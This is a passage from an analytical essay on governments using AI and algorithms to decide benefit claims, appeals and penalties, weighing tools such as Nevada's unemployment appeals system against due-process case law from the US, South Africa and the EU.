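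Drafting is harder to separate from deciding. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a language model helps to write while a judge keeps control of the decision. How much control the judge has may depend on whether the judge or the software first proposes an outcome, and the signed ruling can look the same either way. A judge who reaches a conclusion and then asks software to write it up has made the decision, but software that proposes an outcome for the judge to read has made a recommendation, even if people call it a drafting tool.

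### Disability appeals in the United States

A person whose claim for disability benefits fails can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before one of the Social Security Administration's roughly 1,500 judges, then a review by its Appeals Council. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most claimants between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year for an appeal, and that nearly 110,000 people died before they got a final decision.

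The agency's best-known AI tool, Insight, checks decisions for about 30 kinds of problem after a judge or staff member has drafted them. Social Security Administration (2024) describes real-time alerts that let staff fix a problem before the case moves on. An alert might catch a contradiction, such as a finding that a claimant can't lift heavy boxes alongside a conclusion that she can return to warehouse work.

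Software seems well suited to this. According to Glaze and colleagues, the office that handles the agency's final appeals found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Many probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. But a program that checks a draft for consistency will not detect that a claimant is in more pain than the judge believed.

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration said it was about to finish the nationwide rollout of a system that transcribes hearings with generative AI (*Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings*, 2025). Accuracy matters because anyone who reviews the case later may rely on the transcript, and a small error could turn "I can't stand for an hour" into "I can stand for an hour." The agency's website now calls its AI "super intelligence" (*Super intelligence at Social Security*), which overstates what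 tools for proofreading and transcription do.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada's unemployment appeals, an official called a referee holds the hearing over Zoom. A Google system then compares the transcript with the law and relevant cases and recommends a decision before the referee rules, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that the system analyzes whether the state should approve, deny or modify the claim. The ruling takes effect only if the referee signs it.

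The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation entered the tool for an award in 2025. Its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, claims that the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and made rulings significantly more consistent. However, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in early 2026 that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. The 75% figure therefore probably comes from those tests rather than live appeals.

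Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, which a person would then need 10 to 30 minutes to review. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take slightly longer with the tool (15 minutes instead of 10), and nearly all of the savings would come from complicated ones. A referee who once spent three hours on a difficult case would spend at most half an hour reviewing the ruling. Review by a referee who has heard the witnesses is better than review by someone new to the case, but the tool would mostly save time that referees used to spend thinking about the hardest appeals.

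Nevada's contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, the tool would propose 100 wrong decisions in 1,000 appeals, and claimants would depend on the referees to notice them. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director said staff had fixed both problems, and that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected.

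By September 2026 the department had begun using the technology for appeals, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). One state senator said lawmakers had heard of people who lost their benefits and could not reach a person during the appeal. It isn't clear that the tool played a part in this. Nobody had yet reviewed where the system had failed. Lawmakers plan to consider an oversight bill in the session starting in February 2027.

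### Estonia and China

Many articles say that Estonia has a robot judge. The story goes back to a 2019 Wired report that the country was building a system to decide small claims below €7,000. Estonia's justice ministry denied this in 2022, saying that no such project existed and that it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) still describes Estonia as piloting AI adjudication, and cites the Wired report.

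China has gone much further in bringing software into its courts. Chen and colleagues describe systems that recommend earlier cases and help judges formulate judgments based on them. But in a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, said that AI may not decide cases in place of judges and that its results are only for reference. Judges therefore remain formally responsible for decisions, though the opinion does not establish how often busy judges depart from what the software suggests.

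### "Judge AI"

Since no court has handed its decisions over to machines, the evidence on machine judging comes from experiments. In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either fitted a precedent or went against it.

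Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same four versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the 31 judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked. They call the model a "formalist", roughly someone who applies the legal rule and ignores everything else.

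In the original experiment, the judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Yet their written reasons focused on precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. So judges, like language models, can write reasons that don't match how they reached their decision.

The experiment had only about eight judges for each version, so it could detect a very large effect, such as that of sympathy, but could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. War crimes appeals are also very different from a federal judge's usual work. Running GPT-4o many times shows only what one model does with one case, which is weak evidence for choosing a tribunal's software.

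It is also unclear whether the judges or the model did better. Nobody scored the opinions, as judges would in Volokh's proposed test. The Washington Post columnist Jason Willick, in a piece excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, wrote that the result shows either how fallible or how wise judges are. If the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, as the experiment's designers intended, the model was right to ignore it. But a tribunal deciding what repayment is "reasonable" is often supposed to consider a person's circumstances, and a model that ignored Nora's would make a legal mistake.

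Posner has since discussed a second experiment, on which state's law should govern a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the AI was again formalist, while the judges applied the rules inconsistently. This result favours the software more than the first did, since choosing the applicable law leaves less room for mercy. Posner still thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon.

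### Sentences and the meaning of words

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares criminal sentences chosen by language models with those chosen by judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as the benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper argues that the models must therefore be closer to "any plausible ground truth".

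That doesn't follow, because a program can be closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves are and still be further from the right sentence. Suppose three judges would impose 12, 18 and 30 months for the same crime. Their average is 20 months, and their sentences differ from it by 6.7 months on average. A program that imposes 24 months differs from it by only four. But if the right sentence is 12 months, the program is wrong by 12 months, while the judges are wrong by eight on average. If judges as a group are too harsh, a program that stays close to their average would tend to be too harsh as well. The result is still good evidence that models could make sentences more uniform, which would help a defendant who would otherwise have drawn the strictest judge.

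Some lawyers and judges have also asked chatbots what a disputed word in a contract or statute means. Nora's tribunal might ask one whether monthly loans are "regular support". *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for this use in judges' chambers. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel where a speaker presented a study of more than 800,000 queries, which found that models' answers to such questions were inconsistent over time. Newer models may be more consistent, but if their answers still depend on how the question is worded, whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of influence over how the law is interpreted.

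### Risk scores in criminal courts

The longest record of software advising judges comes from American criminal courts, where simple formulas score the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and separate three questions that people often run together:

- How well does the tool predict?
- Does it predict better than a judge?
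- Do judges decide better when they have its advice?

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose its advice is better than the judge's own view in 100 of 1,000 cases. If judges reject the advice in 70 of those, the tool improves at most 30 decisions, and it may make others worse.

Researchers often use the AUC to measure how well these tools predict offending. It is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Six tools for pretrial decisions scored between 0.64 and 0.73, so they put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Sentencing tools in the larger studies scored between 0.57 and 0.75. These predictions are useful but not very good. Most of the tools are old statistical formulas, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found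 only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board.

Tools are hard to compare with judges because they use different information. A tool uses recorded facts such as age and past charges. A judge can also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which may help. But the judge may also be tired or swayed by a defendant's manner, which probably doesn't help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the evidence mixed.

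On the third question, they conclude that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and researchers know little about when overriding them helps. The New York bail study estimated large gains from a model that replaced the judges' ranking of defendants, but a government that only shows judges a score shouldn't expect gains of that size.

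The review leaves out fully automated adjudication. It examines risk scores partly because the outcome they predict is fairly easy to check, unlike the meaning of "regular support".

### A day in robot court

Chen and colleagues studied whether people would consider a machine judge fair. In September 2020, they asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man named John Smith who wanted a refund for a smudged camera, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. John lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An understandable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor mattered.

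People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision raised it by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was not detectably larger in the sentencing case than in the camera case, even though ten years in prison were at stake in the first and $2,500 in the second.

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail version with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, and the hearing and the understandable decision each added about 0.29. A rough calculation from the published results gives these ratings:

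| | Human judge | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hearing, hard to understand | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hearing, easy to understand | 5.1 | 4.4 |

The AI judge with both improvements therefore matched a human judge who offered neither, but not one who offered both, because the improvements helped the human judge about as much. Chen and colleagues' idea of "algorithmic offsetting" depends on giving people something they didn't have before. That condition might hold for a claimant whose only review so far has been an official reading her file and sending a template letter. The same results suggest that people would see it as a loss if a government replaced Nora's tribunal hearing with an AI hearing.

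Chen and colleagues also asked why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about its accuracy explained about 29% of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness 27%, beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective 12%, and beliefs about whether he had a chance to voice his arguments only 2%. If this is right, people might come to accept machine judges once they believe the machines are accurate. The percentages rest on strong assumptions, though, because the researchers could randomly assign people to a human or an algorithm but could not randomly assign their beliefs. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and people who lose their own cases to a computer may care more about being heard.

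These studies also predate the spread of chatbots. People who now talk to one every day may find an AI hearing less strange, or may have a clearer idea of how AI goes wrong. The National Center for State Courts (2023) reports that people accept AI more readily when it gathers the initial information than at later stages, for reasons that aren't clear. Governments have so far mostly adopted AI for the early stages first, though Nevada's tool is a partial exception.

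### Disputed facts, precedents and juries

Tribunals handle more difficult files than benefits offices do, but they also do things that benefits offices don't. Better software may therefore not gradually take over their work the way it took over the work on Dutch student grants.

When the agency first granted Nora's allowance, it looked up her income in a register. In her appeal, the agency argues that the deposits were income, and her sister swears that they were loans. The Colorado test measured whether software detects that a fact is missing. In Nora's appeal, even if no fact is missing, the tribunal has to choose between two complete accounts that can't both be true. Nevada leaves the credibility of witnesses to its referees, but when a case depends on credibility, a tool can't recommend an outcome from the transcript without assuming something about whom to believe.

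The two sides also want to win and will adapt to whoever decides the case, as lawyers have always tailored arguments to a judge. If software decides, they could test a hundred versions of a witness statement on a similar model and submit the one that works best. Some might also tamper with the model's training data. The speaker at the Harvard panel cited a paper by Google researchers which found that someone could plant a false fact in a language model's training data for as little as $60.

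A tribunal's ruling can also change the rules for other people. Most first-level rulings on benefits bind only the parties, but those of higher courts often bind everyone. Decisions are often routine because earlier disputes settled the questions they raise, and Glaze and colleagues give an example from disability benefits. After court decisions on the evidence of job experts, the Social Security Administration wrote guidelines that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" from a person's age, education, past work and remaining abilities. Judges had argued over these questions case by case, and the guidelines replaced those arguments with a table that a simple program could apply.

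Software that learns from past rulings may predict the next one well, but it is less useful when a court should depart from those rulings. It could also end up learning largely from its own output, if the people deciding cases mostly sign what it proposes. That could happen in Nevada, where the employment department describes a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions refine the tool.

Agencies cannot impose some penalties on their own, however accurate their decisions are. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, had accused a hedge-fund manager of fraud, brought the case before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitles a defendant to a jury when the agency seeks such a penalty for securities fraud. The ruling did not depend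 on whether the agency had decided wrongly, so the agency could not have avoided the jury requirement by using a program that made no errors.

The ruling reaches only some of the decisions that governments want to automate. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which it said include the granting of public benefits, so a federal agency can still refuse a disability claim without a jury. It is less clear whether the agency could fine a claimant for fraud without going to court. The Seventh Amendment also doesn't bind the states, so it would not have helped Patti Jo Cahoo, whom Michigan penalised for not answering a questionnaire.

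## The due-process objection

After *Jarkesy*, people who lose state benefits still have no right to a jury, but the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution protects them. It forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long treated a benefit as property if the law entitles a person to it. Even an accurate program can violate due process. If an agency takes money from 1,000 people and is right about 970 of them, the other 30 need a way to find out what went wrong and have somebody correct it.

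### What a fair procedure contains

New York City used to stop a family's welfare payments before offering a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, lists what the Court required: timely notice with detailed reasons, and a hearing where she could present evidence and confront opposing witnesses. The Court also required an impartial decision-maker, which ruled out any official who had taken part in the original decision.

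Automation can defeat each of these, often unintentionally. Software can send a million notices overnight, but only to the addresses on file. In Michigan, Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire went to an online account she had little reason to check. A notice can also omit what changed. If an agency rewrites its formula and Nora's allowance falls, but her letter gives only the new amount, she will look for the cause in her own circumstances.

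Reasons help Nora only if she can check them. If she is told only "Your assessed need has decreased," she can't tell which answer on a long assessment lowered her score. A hearing is also of little use if the official holding it has to use the software's figure and so can't change the result.

A program gains nothing from refusing Nora, as Coglianese and Lehr pointed out, so impartiality looks like the easiest requirement for software to meet. But the agency chooses the program's settings and may have a budget to protect. And if the official who hears Nora's appeal uses the same software for advice, the system that made the decision also plays a part in reviewing it, which is close to what *Goldberg* forbids an official to do.

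American courts can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind". Ascher and Lewis know of no case where anyone has proved this, but they suggest in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that a language model might meet the description more easily, because its instructions can make it incapable of questioning its premises. They are writing about agencies that make regulations, but a model instructed to treat every unexplained deposit as income could have the same problem.

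### What a hearing is worth

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court made clear that not everyone gets so much. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading medical reports and his written reply, and he could get a full hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that this was enough. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, and the Court thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. It told courts to weigh three factors:

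1. the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the value of an added safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Courts don't usually put numbers on these factors, but doing so shows how they interact. Suppose software is wrong in 8% of cases, and a $300 hearing before an official reduces that to 3%. Hearings then prevent an error in one case out of 20.

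| | Benefit claim | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from one error | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Harm prevented per case (5% of that) | $200 | $1,500 |
| Cost of the hearing | $300 | $300 |
| Net gain per case | −$100 | $1,200 |

With these figures, a hearing is worth its cost when an error does more than $6,000 of harm. So an agency may be right to skip hearings for benefit claims and still need them for penalties, even if its software makes just as many mistakes in both.

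More accurate software makes a hearing less valuable. If a new version were wrong in only 2% of penalty cases and a hearing cut that to 1%, the hearing would prevent $300 of harm per case, barely covering its cost. This is the strongest argument for considering accuracy in due process, and it supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that accurate, cheap software should do well on the usual test. But the agency would have to know the software's error rate on penalties, which it can't infer from the record on routine approvals.

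The agency could also hold hearings only for people who ask. Suppose 200 of 1,000 benefit claimants ask, including 40 of the 50 whose cases a hearing would correct. Those hearings cost $60,000 and prevent $160,000 of harm, so they are worthwhile even though a hearing for everyone isn't. This works only if people the software has wronged know enough to ask, which depends on the notice they receive.

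### What the sum leaves out

A calculation in dollars gives a dollar lost by Nora the same weight as a dollar spent by the treasury. She could lose the flat over an error of $4,000, while spending $300 would hardly affect the treasury. An agency can allow for this by entering a larger figure for the harm, but someone has to choose that figure.

Dignity is harder to quantify. If hearings never changed a result, the calculation would give them no value. Yet a person accused of cheating may want to hear the accusation and answer it to somebody, whether or not she wins. According to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after *Mathews* that the Court had reduced due process to accuracy and neglected dignity, transparency and social trust. Chen and colleagues' experiments give his objection some support, because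 participants rated a procedure as fairer when it included a hearing, even though the man in the story always lost.

The sum also counts only the case in front of the court. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that this is a mistake when software decides, because correcting one program can affect thousands or millions of people. Suppose Nora's $300 hearing reveals that the code applies a rule incorrectly, and that the error has cost 1,000 other claimants $4,000 each. The hearing has then uncovered $4 million of harm. The other claimants benefit only if the agency corrects the code and reopens their cases, but the agency behind Robodebt kept averaging incomes even after repeatedly losing cases.

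Citron also argued that code can itself be a rule. If programmers change how an agency calculates everybody's benefit, they have made general policy, and in the United States an agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments before doing that. She wanted agencies to follow this procedure even when the new policy exists only in software. A court later decided an Arkansas case on almost exactly this point.

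### Cuts to disability care

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving. Arkansas paid for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. Then the state adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. His hours fell to 32, although his condition had not changed, as Brown and colleagues recount. Another patient, an amputee, lost care because the algorithm registered no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*.

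Ledgerwood and others sued, saying that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. The state had published its new rule for comment without mentioning that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm, which covered about 8,000 people, until it had adopted the rule properly.

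This helped thousands of people keep their hours, but it didn't settle whether 32 hours was enough for Ledgerwood. Within days the state issued an emergency rule to keep the algorithm. A court blocked that too, and the state then put an amended version through the ordinary procedure. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the legislators who cleared it said, after hearing from disabled residents, that it was "not the system we want". The paper also reported an obstacle to going back to the nurses: the federal agency that helps pay for the programme told Arkansas that it would not approve a method as subjective as professional discretion. The agency had some reason to worry, since nurses can differ from one another as much as judges do.

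The court in Idaho's case went further and examined the formula. The state pays for disabled adults to live at home. *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) notes that this can save money and improve care compared with an institution. From 2011, an assessor scored each person's needs on a form and typed the scores into a budget tool, which calculated how much the state would spend. The budget for Larkin Seiler, an engineering firm employee with cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012.

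The calculation was in an Excel spreadsheet that Idaho refused to share. Idaho built the tool from 733 people's records, out of 3,512, because it considered only those complete and reliable. Assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages, so typing errors were likely. The state knew it should update the tool every year as costs changed, but it didn't. It also didn't check whether the budgets covered people's needs. A participant could get a larger budget only if her "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase.

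In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the more than 4,000 participants in the class action. Winmill ordered the state to let people see every part of their assessment that they needed to challenge a cut, and to show the disputed parts to the hearing officer, according to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho). He also told Idaho to ensure that each participant had a suitable representative, because people with developmental disabilities could hardly challenge a statistical formula alone. Courthouse News reported that Idaho later agreed in a settlement to develop a new tool and leave existing budgets in place in the meantime.

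The Idaho tool was simple enough for any statistician to check, but the state kept it secret. Requiring simpler software would therefore not have helped the participants.

Courts have disagreed about how much a notice must disclose about the software. Winmill required Idaho to tell people their scores and what the assessor had observed, but did not require it to mention the budget tool. According to Brown and colleagues, a federal court in Arkansas required the notice to mention the algorithm and the specific answers that led to the cut, but did not require a full explanation of how the algorithm worked. The Arkansas requirement seems better, because a person who knows her scores but doesn't know that a formula turned them into hours may argue with the assessor when the formula is at fault.

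### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults of working age who can't support themselves. Applicants had to apply online. Software then checked their names against government databases of taxpayers, students with state aid and people with unemployment insurance, and checked with banks how much money had come into their accounts. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month could lose the grant.

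Suppose Thandi's brother sends her R800 to pay for their mother's funeral. The bank check on her application counts the R800 as income, and the software refuses her. She can appeal, but the regulations forbid her to submit any evidence that wasn't in her application, so nobody will read her brother's message explaining the payment.

In January 2025, the Gauteng High Court struck down both checks in the form set out in the regulations, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The judge, Leonard Twala, found that the databases were out of date, that the government should not expect poor applicants to update them, and that the bank check couldn't distinguish income from other deposits. He also ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and to allow new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded in court that the appeal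 was too narrow.

Twala relied mainly on the right to social assistance in South Africa's constitution, which has no counterpart in the US Constitution, so American courts wouldn't necessarily follow him. But his findings match the requirements in *Goldberg* quite closely, including the one about impartiality. He concluded that the government kept using the bank check partly to reduce the number of recipients. The department had budgeted for 10.5 million people when it introduced the check, and only 5.2 million qualified, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. A wrongful refusal counts as a saving in the treasury's accounts, and an agency weighing costs under *Mathews* has to leave that saving out.

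The government's argument has some force. With so many applicants it needs a cheap check, and the treasury argued that bank accounts were the most reliable evidence of people's income. It has warned that complying with the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. But the ruling also required the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit, so that figure covers more than the cost of a fair procedure.

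The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and the department has since told a parliamentary committee that it was still waiting for the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The appeal court could therefore still overturn Twala's findings.

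### A right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent information that suggested her credit was good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation gave her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the decision. If the firm thinks an explanation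 would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The case was about a private firm, but the regulation also binds public bodies, with some exceptions. If a benefits agency in the EU used a purely automated system to refuse Nora, it would generally have to tell her, on request, which facts about her it had used and how.

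The Court suggested that an explanation might include how far different data would have changed the result. "With an income 40 euros lower, you would have received the allowance" is short, and Nora would know from it to check her income. But such a statement can be true and still hide a bad rule. Australia could truthfully have told many people with Robodebt debts that they would have owed less if their annual income had been lower, without telling them about the averaging. Explaining the procedure actually applied, as the broader duty requires, should have exposed it.

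### Outputs that nobody can explain

US law has no general right of this kind, but it requires courts to set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it relies on a factor that Congress didn't intend it to consider. The Regulatory Review article argues that an agency can't rule this out if it uses a model whose workings nobody can inspect. The model may have picked up a prejudice from the internet posts in its training data, and the reasons it writes when asked may not be what produced its output.

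Officials can hide their reasons too, and courts respond by making agencies follow careful procedures. The article's reply is that governments can't avoid human imperfection but can avoid using AI, and that officials take an oath and are protected if they report wrongdoing. These safeguards probably help against deliberate deceit, but they would not have helped much with the federal judges in the war crimes experiment, whose opinions never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them.

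An agency can also test software in ways it can't test officials. It could run 10,000 files twice, changing only the claimant's sex, and count how many results differed. This would catch some forbidden factors even in a model nobody can explain, though only those somebody thought to test. Nora still wouldn't have a reason she could contest, so testing meets the objection about arbitrariness better than the one about notice.

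Ascher and Lewis argue, more modestly, that an agency relying on a language model should have to explain how it chose and instructed the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. Agencies already have to defend their mathematical models in much the same way. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and limit it to rule-making, but an agency that couldn't answer these questions about its penalty software would be in a weak position in any court.

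### Evaluation as due process

The second factor in *Mathews* is the risk of error, which many agencies have never measured. Ho and colleagues argue that nobody can weigh the factors without knowing that risk, so an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They propose that agencies test a system before relying on it and keep measuring its errors afterwards. They acknowledge that, so far, courts in the main cases about benefit systems have not required such evaluation of a whole system.

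They also think individual hearings do little to make a system accurate, because someone has to appeal and the court then looks only at her case. The federal lawsuit over MiDAS came to depend on the wording of notices and hardly addressed how Michigan could have designed and supervised a better system.

South Africa shows how large the gap can be. In the grant's first weeks, the agency rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants were listed in the unemployment insurance database. According to allAfrica, the agency later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong. At an hour each, hearings for all 2.1 million would have taken more than 1,000 officials a year. If the 85% figure is right, a few officials phoning 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants would have found about 170 mistakes, and could within a week have told the agency to stop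 using the database.

Wisconsin is a more recent example of why claims of accuracy need checking. During the pandemic, the state trained a model on old unemployment claims, and it cleared a backlog of 770,000 claims in a month. The model could approve a claim or leave it for an official. State auditors reported in 2021 that its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%, and that the agency had relied on its initial tests and had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy. In 2023 a senior official nevertheless said that the model "made no mistakes". Ho and colleagues note that the auditors' error rates can't easily be compared with the usual measure for officials, so the model may have been no worse than they were.

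Agencies can do this kind of checking. The US tax authority, the IRS, has tested its telephone advice line since the 1980s by having people call with questions whose answers the testers know, and in 2023 it reported that 90.4% of answers on tax law were correct. When it tried a computer system that guided staff through each call, early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then noticed that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff had used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund more of the system until the IRS had tested it better.

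If agencies have to evaluate their software but not their officials, they may keep a bad manual system because it needs no paperwork. In Missouri, a food-aid agency had so few staff that applicants couldn't get the interview they needed to qualify, and it then refused them for not having had one. They also sued over due process, and a court ordered the agency to improve and to report on its progress. Ho and colleagues therefore want the amount of testing to depend on the stakes, with room for small pilots, and want agencies, wherever possible, to measure how well their officials do.

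### Whether evaluation can replace a hearing

Ho and colleagues present evaluation mainly as a duty that agencies have neglected, rather than as a reason to abolish hearings. But a government that wants to save money could easily use the slogan "evaluation is due process" to justify abolishing them, which raises the question of how far evaluation could replace hearings.

Automated decisions could often do without a prior hearing when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. If an independent audit showed that the software miscalculated one allowance in 1,000, usually by a few euros, holding a hearing before every change would be wasteful. Nora would need a clear letter and an official who could correct the amount quickly. In *Mathews* itself, the Court accepted a written procedure with a hearing afterwards.

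Penalties are different because often only the accused person knows the facts that decide the case. Auditors who rely on the same bank records as the software won't learn that Nora's sister lent her the money unless they ask Nora. If they ask her, let her show the messages and decide whether to believe her, they are holding something very like a hearing. A good evaluation of penalties therefore depends on hearings, or at least thorough interviews, to find out the right answers.

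Evaluation also can't help a person whose case nobody reopens. If a system penalises 100,000 people and is right 97% of the time, it penalises 3,000 of them wrongly, and the accuracy rate doesn't identify them. Nor does it help any of them show that her own penalty was a mistake. She is also in a weak position if her only protection is a test that the agency designs, runs and pays for, whereas she can demand a hearing herself even if the agency is confident in its software.

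Hearings can fail for years if nobody evaluates them. According to Roberts (2026), the groups that sued over South Africa's grant told the appeal court that 99% of appeals were unsuccessful. That could mean that nearly all the refusals were right, or that tribunals can't detect wrong ones without new evidence. The same groups put the database error rate at 33%, which makes the second explanation much more likely. An agency could test its appeals directly by thoroughly investigating a few hundred refusals and checking how many of the wrong ones its tribunal had corrected.

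For penalties, then, agencies should use evaluation in addition to hearings. An agency could offer a hearing before it takes any money, and also investigate a random sample of the people who didn't ask for one. If a hearing or an investigation revealed a fault in the code, the agency could search its records for everyone affected and repay them, including people who never opened the letter.

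## The objection that some decisions require human judgement

Suppose Nora's agency meets every requirement of due process, but a program as accurate as the agency's best official hears and decides her case. Would she lose anything?

People who answer yes usually have one or more of these claims in mind:

- A person can respond to a fact that no rule foresaw.
- A person who judges others could one day be judged in the same way.
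- A person can listen to Nora and understand her situation.
- A person can answer for using force against her.

These are separate claims, and each would rule out different uses of software, but writers often combine them under words like "dignity" or "judgement".

### Facts that no rule foresaw

Suppose Nora's nephew lives with her during the school term, and her sister's deposits pay for his food. Whoever drafted the rule on "regular support" was thinking of claimants who spend relatives' money on themselves. An official who hears about the boy will realise that the deposits leave Nora no better off. A fixed-rule program has no field for recording the nephew, so it counts the deposits as support.

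Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the question being decided. In Nora's case, the question of whether she is being supported becomes one of how much money arrived each month. They add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and might never be able to.

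The claim that software is not ready to make some decisions is easier to defend than the claim that it never will be. A language model can read Nora's letter and would probably have little trouble accounting for a nephew, so failing to notice unforeseen facts is not a permanent limit of software in general.

It may be harder to prove that software handles such facts well, because even a large sample of old files will contain too few of them to measure its performance. Nobody tests officials on rare cases either. We trust them mainly because they have experience of ordinary life and know, for example, what it costs to feed a child.

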